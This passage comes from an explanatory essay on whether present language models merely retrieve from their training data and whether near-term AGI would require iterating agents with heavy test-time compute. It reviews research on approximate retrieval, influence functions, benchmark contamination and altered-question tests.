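# Does Current AI Only Retrieve, and Would Near-Term AGI Need Iterating Agents with Large Real-Time Compute?

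## The claim, its four premises and the terms it uses

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine with abilities as broad as a person's. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic but not general, because it can do nothing else. The term began with a small group of researchers in the 1990s, when most of their colleagues thought the goal eccentric, according to the science writer Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (September 2026). Discussion of AGI now centres on large language models (LLMs), which are neural networks that companies train to predict the next piece of a text and then, usually, train further to follow instructions. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on LLMs.

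Forecasts of AGI often lean on a two-part claim. Its first part is that present models only look up and recombine what they met in training, and so cannot troubleshoot or solve a new problem. Its second part is that AGI in the next few years would therefore need agents that try something, check the result and try again, with a great deal of computing power while they work. As an argument it has four premises:

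1. Present AI only retrieves. It reproduces or lightly adapts material from its training data or from a source it looks up.
2. Retrieval cannot solve novel problems, meaning problems for which the solver had neither the solution nor the solution to a near variant.
3. Agents that iterate supply what is missing.
4. Iteration at the level AGI requires takes a large amount of computation at the moment of use.

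Therefore near-term AGI needs iterating agents and large computation at the moment of use.

Careful versions of these premises exist in the research literature. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that tests AI systems on unfamiliar puzzles and games, states the first premise in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describing one class of language model as "limited to memorization and interpolative retrieval of patterns found in their training data". The foundation credits the change since then to reasoning at the time of the test. On computation, Ord (2025) argues in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* that if developers came to rely on computing power at the moment of use, each tenfold increase in that power could raise the cost of running a system by up to ten times. The first human-level systems might then cost more than the people they match.

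The Foundation's sentence covers only models that do no extra computation when given a task, while the popular claim covers all of "present AI".

### How a language model produces text

A neural network consists of layers of simple calculating units joined by connections, each with a strength called a weight. In training, software shows the network some text, compares its prediction of the next piece with the actual next piece, and adjusts the weights so that the prediction would have been slightly better. It repeats this an enormous number of times. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 experts, the early layers come to respond to simple features of the input and the deeper layers combine these into more abstract ones. The finished model contains no searchable file of its training text. Whatever it retains of that text is in the weights, which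 is one reason people disagree about what "retrieval" means here.

The pieces of text, called tokens, may be short words, parts of longer words or punctuation marks. To produce text, the network passes all the tokens so far through its layers once and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. This single run is called a forward pass. After "The capital of France is", nearly all the probability falls on "Paris". Software then picks a token, often with a little randomness, adds it to the end of the text and runs the network again on the longer text, so an answer of 500 tokens takes 500 forward passes.

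The network has a fixed number of layers, so every token gets the same number of layers of calculation, whether the answer is hard or easy. But each token the network writes becomes input for the next pass. In modern networks, a mechanism called attention lets each pass use the earlier parts of the text that are relevant to the next token. A model can therefore write down an intermediate result and use it later. Writing more text gives the model more calculation and more room for working notes, but it does not change the weights set in training.

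### One broken program, three systems

Suppose a shopkeeper has a short program that reads a file of the week's takings and prints the daily average. It prints 600, but the till's record gives 900.

A base model is a language model that has been trained to predict text but not yet trained to reason at length. Given the program followed by the words "The bug is", it continues the text the way similar documents continue. The program divides the total by 7, and dividing by a fixed number is a common mistake, so the continuation may well name it. But training rewarded the model for likely continuations, which aren't always correct, so it may instead name another common mistake or continue with one programmer's complaint about another.

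A reasoning model has had further training, mostly by reinforcement learning, in which developers give it problems, check its answers and strengthen whatever led to good ones. Before answering, it writes out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought. Here it might write that the program adds up the lines of the file and divides by 7, but a shop that closes on Sundays would have only six lines. The average would then be too low, so the program should divide by the number of lines. The model would have found a real fault and fixed it correctly without seeing the file.

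An agent is a model running in a loop in which it acts, observes the result and chooses its next action. Ordinary software called the harness carries out the model's commands and returns the results as new text. The agent opens the file and finds six lines. It replaces the 7 with a count of the lines, runs the program and gets 700, which is still wrong. It goes back to the file and finds one day's takings written as "1,200". The program cuts each line at the comma, so it counts that day as 1. The agent removes the comma, runs the program again and gets 900, which matches the till's record. A verifier is anything that checks a proposed answer, and here it is the till's record. Other verifiers include software tests, proof checkers and laboratory experiments.

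The agent can use the same reasoning model as before. The loop gives the model facts that it could not have worked out by thinking about the program alone, such as the comma in the file. The loop also adds computation, because each command and result lengthens the text that the model must process. Researchers call the computation used while a model works on a task "test-time compute", to distinguish it from the computation used in training. People usually mean test-time compute when they say that AGI would need large "real-time" compute.

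The argument is ambiguous about what "present AI" includes. Agents are already products, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists ChatGPT Agent and Claude Code among them. If "present AI" includes such agents, the premise that present AI only retrieves contradicts the premise that iterating agents supply what retrieval lacks. If it means base models alone, the two premises are consistent, but the first half of the claim then describes a component that few people use by itself.

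An iterating agent is built around a language model, so anyone who holds that the model only retrieves has to explain how running it in a loop yields more than retrieval. The best available answer is that the verifier rejects wrong guesses and the environment supplies information that was never in the training data. That is clearly enough for the shopkeeper's program, but it might not be for a problem where the right idea is rare among the model's guesses, or where nothing can easily check a guess.

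### Three definitions of AGI

François Chollet, who devised the first ARC puzzles, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that intelligence is how efficiently a system acquires skills, not which skills it ends up with. His measure covers a stated range of tasks and accounts for the system's prior knowledge, its experience and the difficulty of generalizing. If two systems start with the same knowledge and reach the same skill, the one that needed less experience is more intelligent. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* justifies measuring efficiency on the grounds that a developer with unlimited training data can make a system skilled at almost any task, which hides how poorly it handles tasks it wasn't prepared for. *ARC-AGI-3* defines AGI as a system that can learn every skill people can, each at least as efficiently as they do.

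An agent's efficiency depends on what is counted. In its interactive games, the Foundation counts moves but not reasoning steps or retries inside the model. An agent that reasons at length and makes few moves can therefore score well, while one that acts by trial and error scores badly, although both iterate and both may use a great deal of computing power. Joscha Bach, an AGI researcher whom Musser interviewed, has a stricter standard. He thinks a truly intelligent system should not need vast computing power for even the simplest query. By that standard, heavy test-time compute is a sign that AGI has not arrived, and the argument's conclusion comes close to contradicting itself.

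The best-known economic definition of AGI is in OpenAI's 2018 charter: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Because it requires autonomy, a system that only answered questions could not qualify, however good its answers, so the conclusion's claim about agents is nearly true by definition. The claim about computation doesn't follow from the definition, since the charter sets no limit on computing power and leaves open whether a system "outperforms" a worker if it does the job better but costs ten times the wage. Novel problems matter less under this definition than under Chollet's, because they count only to the extent that most paid work consists of them. OpenAI has since become less specific. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) kept AGI in the company's mission but did not define it.

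Related definitions leave out the economic criterion and cover cognitive tasks in general. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, emphasizes breadth. He told Musser that AGI arrived with the first language models, which could do many things they had not been directly trained to do. If he is right, AGI already exists and there is no need to forecast its arrival.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as a system that at least equals a well-educated adult in both the breadth of its mental abilities and its skill in each. It scores systems on ten abilities, following the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human abilities, which underlies most modern IQ tests: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, long-term memory storage, long-term memory retrieval, visual processing, auditory processing and speed.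 Each ability counts for 10% of the score, and 100% is AGI. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%.

Solving novel problems falls mainly under on-the-spot reasoning, where GPT-5 already scored 7 out of 10. The widest gap was in long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from experience and retain what was learned. Both models scored zero on it. An agent can work around this by feeding long notes back into its input or by searching a database, but Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and warn against mistaking them for the missing ability. Long deliberation can also lower the score, since speed is one of the ten abilities. An agent with unlimited computing power might therefore solve every new problem it was given and still fall short of AGI because it forgot each one afterwards.

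How far short a system falls depends on how its ability scores are combined. With equal weights, a system could reach 90% with no long-term memory, which Hendrycks and colleagues concede would be misleading. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) treats general intelligence as adequacy across all the abilities together, and compares models under different ways of averaging. A geometric mean, for instance, multiplies the scores instead of adding them, so a single zero brings the total to zero.

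These differences became public when OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended a press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". Fried (2026) reported for Axios in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that Brockman personally believed the company had reached AGI. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, connected the announcement to the charter's economic definition, while Horne (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*, noted that the company was not officially calling the model AGI. The ARC Prize Foundation found that Astra had passed its human baseline for efficiency. But in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* it wrote, "we are not claiming that it is AGI", because the benchmark's games are closed and predictable in ways the world is not.

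Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, had shown the same thing more systematically a few months earlier. He tested the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks against several kinds of definition, using sources from 2024 and 2025. The claim held only under a definition based on performance. It did not hold under definitions based on psychological profiles or skill acquisition, and it could not be judged under economic definitions without evidence that the systems were replacing labour. He did all the scoring himself, so the exercise is more an illustration than a measurement, but it makes the point that more evidence about a system will not settle a disagreement about what "AGI" means.

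### What "needs" can mean

The conclusion that near-term AGI "needs" iterating agents and large test-time compute can mean that they are logically necessary, so nothing could be AGI without them. A single possible counterexample would refute that, even one that nobody can build for decades. The human brain is the natural candidate. ARC Prize, comparing Astra's costs with those of its human testers, assumed that a brain runs on 20 watts and put the electricity for a 90-minute session at about 0.6 cents. This shows that general intelligence does not require much electricity, but it leaves open how much computation is required, because the brain may perform a huge number of calculations with little energy. People also iterate, so the brain is not a counterexample to the need for iteration.

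Even if true, the four premises do not show that AGI needs iterating agents. If such agents supply what present AI lacks, they are one way of closing the gap. The claim also requires that nothing else would close it in time, and better training is an obvious alternative. Ord describes how this worked in AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. A network suggested moves, and a search procedure ran it thousands of times to look many moves ahead, which improved play but took much more computation. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the outcome of its own search, so that it came closer to the better move without searching, and repeated the cycle. This moved computation from use to training, whereas the claim about AGI concerns computation during use.

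Read as a forecast, the claim is more modest and much harder to dismiss. It means that iterating agents with a lot of test-time compute are the likeliest route to AGI, given current methods and only a few years to go. The human brain doesn't count against this, because nobody expects to build one by 2030. The relevant evidence is what models can do with and without the loop, how much the loop costs to run, and how quickly training lets models achieve the same gains without it. The forecast could also be right about systems built in 2027 but wrong about those built in 2030.

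## What it means to say that a model only retrieves

People use "retrieval" to mean several different things, and whether current AI only retrieves depends on which one they mean. A puzzle shows the differences. Someone has a tap and two unmarked jugs, which hold 7 and 5 litres, and wants exactly 4 litres of water. They can fill the large jug, then fill the small one from it, which leaves 2 litres in the large jug. They then empty the small jug, pour the 2 litres into it and refill the large jug. Topping up the small jug from the large one takes 3 litres, which leaves 4 litres in the large jug.

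A model could produce this solution by verbatim recall: its training data contained the puzzle with these numbers, and it reproduces the printed answer. Or it could look up a document, by searching the web for a page of jug puzzles and copying from it, in which case the solution never had to be in its weights. (In 2025 GPT-5 "solved" several of the mathematician Paul Erdős's problems this way, by finding solutions already in print.)

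Adapting a remembered solution takes a little more than recalling it. A better-known version of the puzzle has jugs of 5 and 3 litres and the same target. A model that remembers its solution can replace 5 with 7 and 3 with 5 and keep every step. The substitution happens to work here, but with jugs of 8 and 5 litres the same steps would leave 6 litres instead of 4.

A model could solve a jug puzzle by recombining remembered procedures, even with no jug puzzle in memory. Suppose it has learned from algebra texts how to find whole numbers that fit an equation, and from other texts what happens when people pour liquids. Each filling of the large jug adds 7 litres and each emptying of the small one removes 5, so to end with 4 litres the model needs whole numbers *a* and *b* for which 7*a* − 5*b* = 4. Setting both to 2 works, since 14 − 10 = 4. The model then has to find a workable order for the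 two fillings and two emptyings.

Searching a space of candidate solutions uses no past solution. A short program with no training data can start with both jugs empty, list every state that one filling, emptying or pouring can produce, then list every state that one more move can produce, and continue until a jug holds 4 litres. There are only 48 combinations of whole litres, and the search succeeds at the sixth move. A model may have learned how to search from a textbook, but the textbook did not contain the answer, so it makes little sense to call the result retrieval.

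The premise that AI "reproduces or lightly adapts" its sources covers recall, lookup and adaptation, but not search. Much of the dispute over the premise is about whether it also covers recombination.

### Kambhampati's "approximate retrieval"

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University who works on automated planning, gave the retrieval view its best-known form. *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (Kambhampati, 2024) describes what LLMs do as "universal approximate retrieval". An LLM combines pieces of its training data instead of returning exact records as a database does. In Kambhampati's account, this explains both its apparent creativity and its invented facts. He contrasts such retrieval with "principled reasoning", which often requires a difficult search.

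He also proposed a test in which the actions and objects in a planning problem are given meaningless names. A model that plans by retrieving text about similar plans should then do far worse, while a program that plans by search should do as well as before. A model that planned equally well with either set of names would therefore contradict the theory. GPT-4 did far worse with the meaningless names, as the theory predicted, but newer models have come much closer to doing equally well with both. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of 360 planning tasks with the ordinary names and 231 with random ones.

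Kambhampati would count recombining procedures as retrieval if the model puts them together because they look right together. He divides planning into having the relevant knowledge, such as what each action requires and changes, and assembling that knowledge into a plan whose steps do not interfere with each other. Only the assembly is reasoning in his sense, and it requires the model to reliably fit procedures together so that the plan works, which he said in 2024 LLMs could not do.

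His position has since become harder to refute. *(How) Do Reasoning Models Reason?* (Kambhampati, Stechly and Valmeekam, 2025) describes the extra training of reasoning models as "iteratively compiling reasoning into retrieval". On that description, any skill a model gains from training counts as retrieval, however well it works. But the paper also makes the testable claim that a model trained on problems of a certain size, such as multiplications with a certain number of digits, quickly loses its ability to guess well as the problems get larger. A model that stayed accurate on numbers far larger than those in its training would be evidence against that claim.

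Another of his claims from the same year is less clear. The trade site PPC Land quotes him as saying that neither LLMs nor reasoning models can go beyond humanity's "knowledge closure". If the closure means everything that follows logically from what people know, it already includes every theorem provable from accepted axioms, so no machine proof could refute him. If it means only what people have already worked out, one new proof would refute him, and a general-purpose OpenAI model produced one in May 2026 when it solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question in mathematics.

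By then Kambhampati had a hypothesis about what the chain of thought is for. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* he places reasoning models somewhere between pattern matching and reasoning, closer to pattern matching. He compares their intermediate text to mumbling to oneself to jog the memory: the words hardly matter, although related ones may help, so long as they shake something useful loose. In a position paper for a 2026 machine-learning conference, Kambhampati and colleagues put a version of the idea as an inequality. For a task *T* there may be some added text *A* such that

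P(the model solves *T*, given *T* and *A*) > P(the model solves *T*, given *T* alone).

They suggest that a reasoning model has learned to write such an *A* for itself. The inequality alone rules out very little, because a correct derivation is also an added text that makes the right answer more probable. The further claim that *A* need not be a derivation, or even make sense, is what makes the hypothesis substantive. Experiments that replace the chain of thought with wrong or irrelevant text give this claim some support.

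In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested whether intermediate text helps models answer simple factual questions, which require little beyond retrieval. They used three models whose reasoning could be switched on and off, and took up to 100 answers to each question. With reasoning on, all three models found correct answers that they almost never produced with it off. Some of the gain came from extra computation alone, since meaningless filler raised one model's accuracy from 20.6% to 26.2% on one set of questions.

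Related facts accounted for more of the gain from reasoning. In *Thinking to recall*, Gekhman and Herzig (2026) extracted the facts that the model had written in its chain of thought and removed any statement that gave away the answer. Giving the remaining facts to the same model with reasoning switched off recovered most of the gain. In one example, a model could name the tenth king of Nepal only after it had listed the first nine.

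Thinking seems to help mostly with facts already in the weights. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) reports that thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that reasoning models had stored but could not state directly, and only 5–15% of the facts they had not stored.

So Kambhampati is right that intermediate text can help a model recall facts. But these results don't establish whether models produce proofs or repair programs in the same way, because almost none of the questions required the model to derive anything. The content of the text also mattered more than "mumbling" suggests, since Gekhman and colleagues found that chains containing an invented fact were less likely to end in a correct answer. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that reasoning models do not recall facts as well as they can unless they are told to think step by step, an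 instruction they do not need for mathematics or code. This counts a little against the idea that their mathematical reasoning also works by aiding recall, because one would then expect them to think step by step about factual questions without being told.

### Chollet's store of programs

François Chollet's version is about what the model has stored. His *How I think about LLM prompt engineering* compares an LLM to a database with two unusual features. Its contents form a continuous space, so a prompt can land between two stored items and return something nobody put in, which may be useful or nonsense. Many of the contents are also what he calls vector programs, operations that turn one text into another. In a request to rewrite a poem in the style of Shakespeare, "rewrite this in the style of" is a key that picks out a program, and the poem and "Shakespeare" are its inputs.

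Chollet offers this as one mental model among several and names no result that would refute it. But the view implies that a model's success should depend on wording that adds no information about the task, because changing the wording changes the key.

*Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (Wang, Dravid and colleagues, 2026) reports an example of this. The researchers tested Olmo-3-7B, a base model with publicly released training data, on a standard set of mathematics problems. The model solved 42% of them on its own, and 78% when they fixed the first two tokens of its response as a full stop with two line breaks and then "Okay". A version trained by reinforcement learning solved 75%.

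"Okay" opened 83% of the synthetic worked reasoning in a late stage of the model's training data, which might explain the word's effect on accuracy. To check, the researchers replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout 10 billion tokens of that data and repeated this stage of training. When made to start its answers with "Chicken", the original model scored 2.4%, and on one problem it ignored the question and made up another about chicken nuggets. The retrained model scored 37.2% with the same opening, almost the same as it scored with "Okay".

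This is very close to a program key in Chollet's sense, because the word is arbitrary and its effect comes entirely from the training data. Wang and colleagues also found that different openings put the model into internal states that correlate with different types of training document. But the key retrieved a method rather than an answer, and the model still had to apply that method to the problem. Longer answers alone do not explain the gain, because some other openings produced answers twice as long but scored below the model with no fixed opening.

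Chollet's picture also implies, more boldly, that a base model should fail whenever the program it needs is neither in the store nor between stored programs. But nobody can inspect what lies "between", so a supporter of the picture can call any success interpolation after the fact. With his ARC puzzles, Chollet tries to avoid this problem by setting tasks that no stored program should fit.

On this view, blending two stored programs clearly counts as retrieval. Running one program on the output of another is harder to classify, and the essay doesn't discuss it, even though the algebraic solution to the jug puzzle requires it.

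### Which training documents shape an answer

If models solved problems by recall or light adaptation, documents containing the answer should have an outsized effect on what they write. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for that effect. The direct method would be to delete one document from the training data, train the model again and see how much less likely the answer becomes. Nobody can afford to do this for millions of documents, so they estimated the result with an influence function. In simplified form, the influence of a document *d* on an answer *a* is

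influence(*d*, *a*) = *g*ₐᵀ *H*⁻¹ *g*_d.

Here *g*_d lists how a small change in each weight would change the model's error on the document, and *g*ₐ does the same for the answer. If the two lists agree, the weight changes that taught the model the document also made the answer more likely. *H* describes how sharply the average training error curves as the weights change, and *H*⁻¹ corrects for some weights being able to change much more than others without raising that error much.

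They studied two models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights. They gave each model 40 factual questions and 40 easy mathematical ones, which involved arithmetic such as (7 − 4) × 7, slopes of lines or simple equations. For each question, they ranked 5 million documents sampled from the training data, about 2.5 billion tokens in total.

With the smaller model, the 500 most influential documents included the answer to 55% of the factual questions and 7.4% of the mathematical ones. With the larger model, the figures were 30% and zero. Answers to the mathematical questions were often in the sample, but the documents containing them had little influence. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, the researchers found answers to individual steps in documents outside the top 500.

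The documents that ranked highly often showed how to do the calculation. Code or formulas for finding a slope appeared in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger one. A document that influenced the answer to one slope question tended to influence the others too, even when the numbers were different. For factual questions, the influential documents mostly varied from one question to the next.

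This is good evidence that models do not answer such questions by recalling the answers. It is weaker evidence about novel problems, because school textbooks cover slopes thoroughly, and applying one formula to new numbers is very different from combining several procedures in a way nobody has tried. The method also left out the later training that teaches models to follow instructions, and it treated the attention mechanism as fixed. The sample might have missed a few rare documents on which the models relied. Ruis and colleagues think this unlikely, partly because the influential documents were clearly relevant, and partly because control questions that looked similar but needed no reasoning mostly lacked the shared pattern of influence. They do not deny that models sometimes retrieve solutions, especially to test questions that appear often in the training data.

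A later study, *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026), raises doubts about influence functions themselves. It trained small models with and without the sentences bearing on a particular fact or grammatical pattern, and kept the cases where only the model that had seen the sentences learned the fact or pattern. A good influence function should rank those sentences highest. For one grammatical pattern, up to 86% of the top ten sentences were of the right kind. For facts the share never exceeded 35%, and with models trained on Wikipedia, most of the top sentences mentioned only half of the fact, such as Paris without France.

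A document can therefore matter a great deal and still rank low, so the missing mathematical answers are weaker evidence than they first appear. The gap between facts and mathematics is harder to dismiss because Ruis and colleagues used the same method for both. If that method misses documents that support facts, the true gap could be wider than the one they measured. But the method might miss even more documents for arithmetic, which Sindlinger and colleagues did not test.

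*Influence Functions for Efficient Data Selection in Reasoning* (Humane, Cudrano and colleagues, 2025) applies influence functions to training models to reason, a stage that Ruis and colleagues left out. It uses them to choose which worked solutions to keep, and the resulting models did better at mathematics than those trained on solutions chosen by two common alternatives. Influence scores can therefore help identify useful examples, but this result does not show whether a model takes answers or methods from those examples.

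### Human experts also recombine

When told that models only retrieve, people often reply that human experts work from memory too. A doctor combines a textbook diagnosis with what she knows about a patient's other illness, and a mathematician joins two known lemmas in a new proof. Kambhampati partly agrees. He says that LLMs have almost as much trouble memorizing exactly as people do, and that it is hard to tell whether a person is remembering a solution or working one out.

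The reply seriously weakens the argument about AGI, which needs both the premise that present AI only retrieves and the premise that retrieval cannot solve novel problems. No single meaning of "retrieval" makes both plausible. If recombining procedures counts as retrieval, then the doctor and the mathematician are only retrieving, and retrieval can solve novel problems, because people solve them this way. If it doesn't count, then present AI does more than retrieve wherever models recombine procedures, and the evidence from training data suggests that even the models of 2024 had gone beyond recall in school mathematics.

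It does much less to show that the models are as good as the experts. Two systems can both recombine what they know and still differ greatly in how far they get from familiar cases and how often they are right. Kambhampati's standard for reasoning requires a system to establish from first principles that its hunch is correct, and plenty of recombination by both people and machines doesn't meet it. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argues in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) that AI is an "alien intelligence" with non-human mechanisms. If so, a model that matches an expert on familiar cases may fail on unfamiliar ones that the expert would find easy.

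Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta that it is more productive to ask what models can do than to argue about how they do it. That is mostly right for forecasting, but a correct answer is poor evidence of what a model can do if the model already had the answer. Kambhampati gives the example of the interview question "Why are manhole covers round?" It may have revealed something about a candidate's reasoning when it was new, but a good answer now mostly shows that the candidate has practised on old interview questions.

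## How tests tell a recalled answer from a worked-out one

To find out whether a model already had an answer, researchers change the question so that a remembered answer would be wrong or useless, then check whether the model still succeeds. What they can learn depends on how new the changed question is.

### Degrees of novelty

The puzzle about measuring 4 litres with jugs of 7 and 5 litres can be made new in several ways. The smallest change is new wording, such as a story about a wine merchant with two barrels. New numbers, such as jugs of 8 and 5 litres, go a little further. A new combination joins the puzzle to another familiar task, for example by pricing each litre drawn from the tap and asking for the cheapest solution. A new rule can add something textbooks don't cover, such as a small jug that leaks a litre every time someone lifts it. The most novel problems are those to which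 nobody knows the answer, such as open questions in mathematics.

Many tests for memorization reword a problem or change its numbers, which is easy to do in bulk. Rewording doesn't make a problem novel in the sense that matters for the claim about AGI, and new numbers rarely do, because the solver may still know the solution to a similar problem. A model that fails a reworded question has probably been relying on the wording, but one that passes may still be adapting a remembered solution. If the problem uses a new rule, a pass is strong evidence of something beyond recall, while a failure may only mean that the problem was hard.

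### Searching for the test questions

Contamination is the presence of test questions, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. Most companies keep that data private, so Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, instead searched the web for 513 questions from MMLU, a public multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. They counted a question as contaminated if the search results contained its correct answer and more than 30% of its eight-word sequences. By that standard, 13.8% of the questions were contaminated.

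A page on the web may not have been in the training data, and a model trained on it may not have retained it, so Reddy and Karmakar also tested memory directly. In one version, they hid a wrong option, told the model which option was right, and asked for the hidden text. In another, they hid a word of the question. On average across six models, 72.5% of the questions counted as memorized, meaning the model reproduced enough of the hidden text. That figure is probably too high, because many words in an exam question are easy to guess from the rest. For example, a model shown the options 2, 4 and 6 could guess that the hidden one is 8 without having seen the exam.

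A model that has memorized a question may have been able to answer it anyway. To see how much the exact wording mattered, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite 100 questions to refer to their subjects indirectly, by an associated event or property. Average accuracy fell from 61.5% to 54.5%, which suggests that familiar wording helped but that most of the correct answers did not depend on it.

Test designers can make it much less likely that a model has seen the answers by writing questions after its training has ended or by keeping them secret, as ARC Prize does with some of its puzzles. But a secret question can still be a near copy of a published one.

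### Altering a familiar question

Some tests change a question's details but not the method needed to solve it. In *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026) used a question a child can answer: Alice has *N* brothers and *M* sisters, so how many sisters does Alice's brother have? The answer is *M* + 1, because Alice is also his sister. They changed only the two numbers, kept both at 7 or below, and ran each version at least 30 times. GPT-4 was right almost every time with one pair of numbers and almost never with another.

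Anyone who understood the family relationships would do equally well with any small numbers. To rule out trouble with arithmetic or family words, the researchers asked control questions about the same family, such as how many siblings Alice has, and the models answered these reliably. Early reasoning models, including o1-mini and DeepSeek-R1, did better on the original question, but their results still varied widely. For these models, high scores on much harder public exams poorly predicted whether they could reliably solve a simple problem.

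Other alterations remove the familiar answer. Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025), in *None of the Others*, replaced the right option in multiple-choice questions with "None of the other answers", making that the right option. A model can then no longer succeed by choosing the phrase that goes with the question, and has to reject every other option instead. Models lost an average of 57% of their original accuracy on MMLU. OpenAI's o3-mini dropped from 89% to 65%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86% to 40%, and GPT-3.5 Turbo from 66% to 9%.

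The researchers made the same change to a Spanish university-entrance exam that had never been public, and the average loss there was 50%. Memorized exam questions therefore cannot be the main cause of the drop, because the private exam would then have shown a much smaller one. GPT-3.5's score of 9% points to another cause. Blind guessing among four options gives 25%, so the model is avoiding the right option. Exam writers often include "none of the others" as a wrong answer, and the model may have learned to avoid it. That is a real fault that comes from the training data, but it reflects a pattern in how exams are written rather than memorized answers.

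This weakness has been shrinking. In *On the Limits of LLM Reasoning* (2026), Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco conclude that models trained to reason lose much less accuracy on such tests than other models do, and that a model's size poorly predicts its loss.

Tests can also alter a question so that the remembered answer is wrong. In a well-known riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday. The solution is that his horse is called Sunday. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) changed the last word to "Monday", so the answer is simply that he stayed one night. They made 30 such pairs, put each item to nine models ten times, and gave the same items to 100 people. On average, the models got 84.9% of the original riddles right and 50.7% of the altered ones. In nine out of ten errors on the altered riddles, the model invented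 a trick where there was none.

The researchers also measured how well each model had memorized the riddles, by giving it the first 40% of each riddle's words and asking for the rest word for word. The better a model had memorized a riddle, the more likely it was to solve it and the less likely it was to answer the look-alike correctly. This is about as direct as evidence of recall can be without access to the training data.

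| Solver | Genuine riddles | Look-alikes | Riddles continued almost word for word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 98.8% | 30.1% | 43% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.8% | 91.1% | 43% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.1% | 43.5% | 30% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.3% | 61.6% | 10% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% | not tested |

But Gemini 3.1 Pro recalled as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6 and was hardly ever fooled, so having a riddle memorised evidently doesn't force a model to give the old answer. The conditions also favoured quick association, because no model ran in an extended reasoning mode and the instructions asked for one answer with a one-sentence explanation. The study shows that many 2026 models answer from memory by default when a question looks familiar, but it didn't test whether they would still be fooled after reasoning at length.

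### Fictitious twins and a bound on recall

Riddles are a special case because their wording is fixed and famous. To test models on ordinary factual text, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026), in *MemoReason*, took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles, wrote 12 questions about each, and then made copies with invented people, places, dates and quantities. Rules kept each copy consistent, so if an accident injured nine people and killed five, the invented numbers also had to add up to the invented total. A model can answer a question about the Apollo programme from the article or from memory, but it can answer one about an invented space programme only from the article.

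All nine models did worse on the twins when a question required reasoning and its answer had changed. The average losses were between 6.5 and 8.1 percentage points. Scores fell most on questions that required inference rather than arithmetic or dates, and one small model lost 15.7 points on them.

If models had recalled the real-world answer instead of reasoning, they should have given that answer for the twin as well. But when they got a reasoning question about a twin wrong, their answer matched the real one in only 1.0% to 3.2% of cases, depending on the model. Familiar names seem to help models follow a text without supplying the answer, though Tighidet and colleagues do not settle how the names help. When they raised the reasoning effort of one OpenAI model from low to medium, it did better on both kinds of document, but the gap between them remained.

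Accuracies on originals and variants also put a limit on how much recall can explain. Let *a* be a model's accuracy on the originals and *b* its accuracy on the variants. Let *x* be the share of all questions that the model got right only because it remembered the answer. If the remembered answer is wrong for the variant, the model will fail the variant of every such question, apart from lucky guesses. Those questions must therefore all be among the model's failures on the variants:

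*x* ≤ 1 − *b*.

Dividing by *a* turns this into a share of the model's successes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 95.67% on the real documents and 92.30% on the twins, so *x* is at most 7.70 points, and recall explains at most 7.70 / 95.67, or about 8%, of its successes. On genuine riddles, the same calculation gives a limit of 71% for Claude Opus 4.6 but only 9% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. We can estimate *x* instead of limiting it if we assume that the variants are exactly as hard as the originals for a solver who remembers neither, and that memory helps in no other way. Then *x* = *a* − *b*, which for Sonnet 4.6 is 3.37 points, or 3.5% of its successes.

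These numbers are reliable only if their assumptions hold. The limit fails if a remembered answer can also be right for the variant, as in the MemoReason questions that have the same answer in both versions. The estimate fails if the variants are harder for some other reason. For example, subtracting GPT-3.5's 9% on the "none of the others" questions from 66% would count a tendency to avoid one option as recall. Also, *x* leaves out answers that the model recalled but could have worked out. Comparing accuracies can't detect those, but they matter little when forecasting what the model can do.

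The main limitation of *x* is that it covers only remembered answers. A model that applies a remembered method to new names and numbers passes both versions, so a low *x* rules out recall of the answers but not adaptation or recombination.

### What people's scores add

The weakest part of most of these comparisons is the assumption that both versions are equally hard, and the best way to check it is to give both to people. In the riddle study, people scored 30 points higher on the look-alikes than on the riddles. People and models read the same words, so the models' drop on the look-alikes cannot be due to those questions being harder in general or strangely worded.

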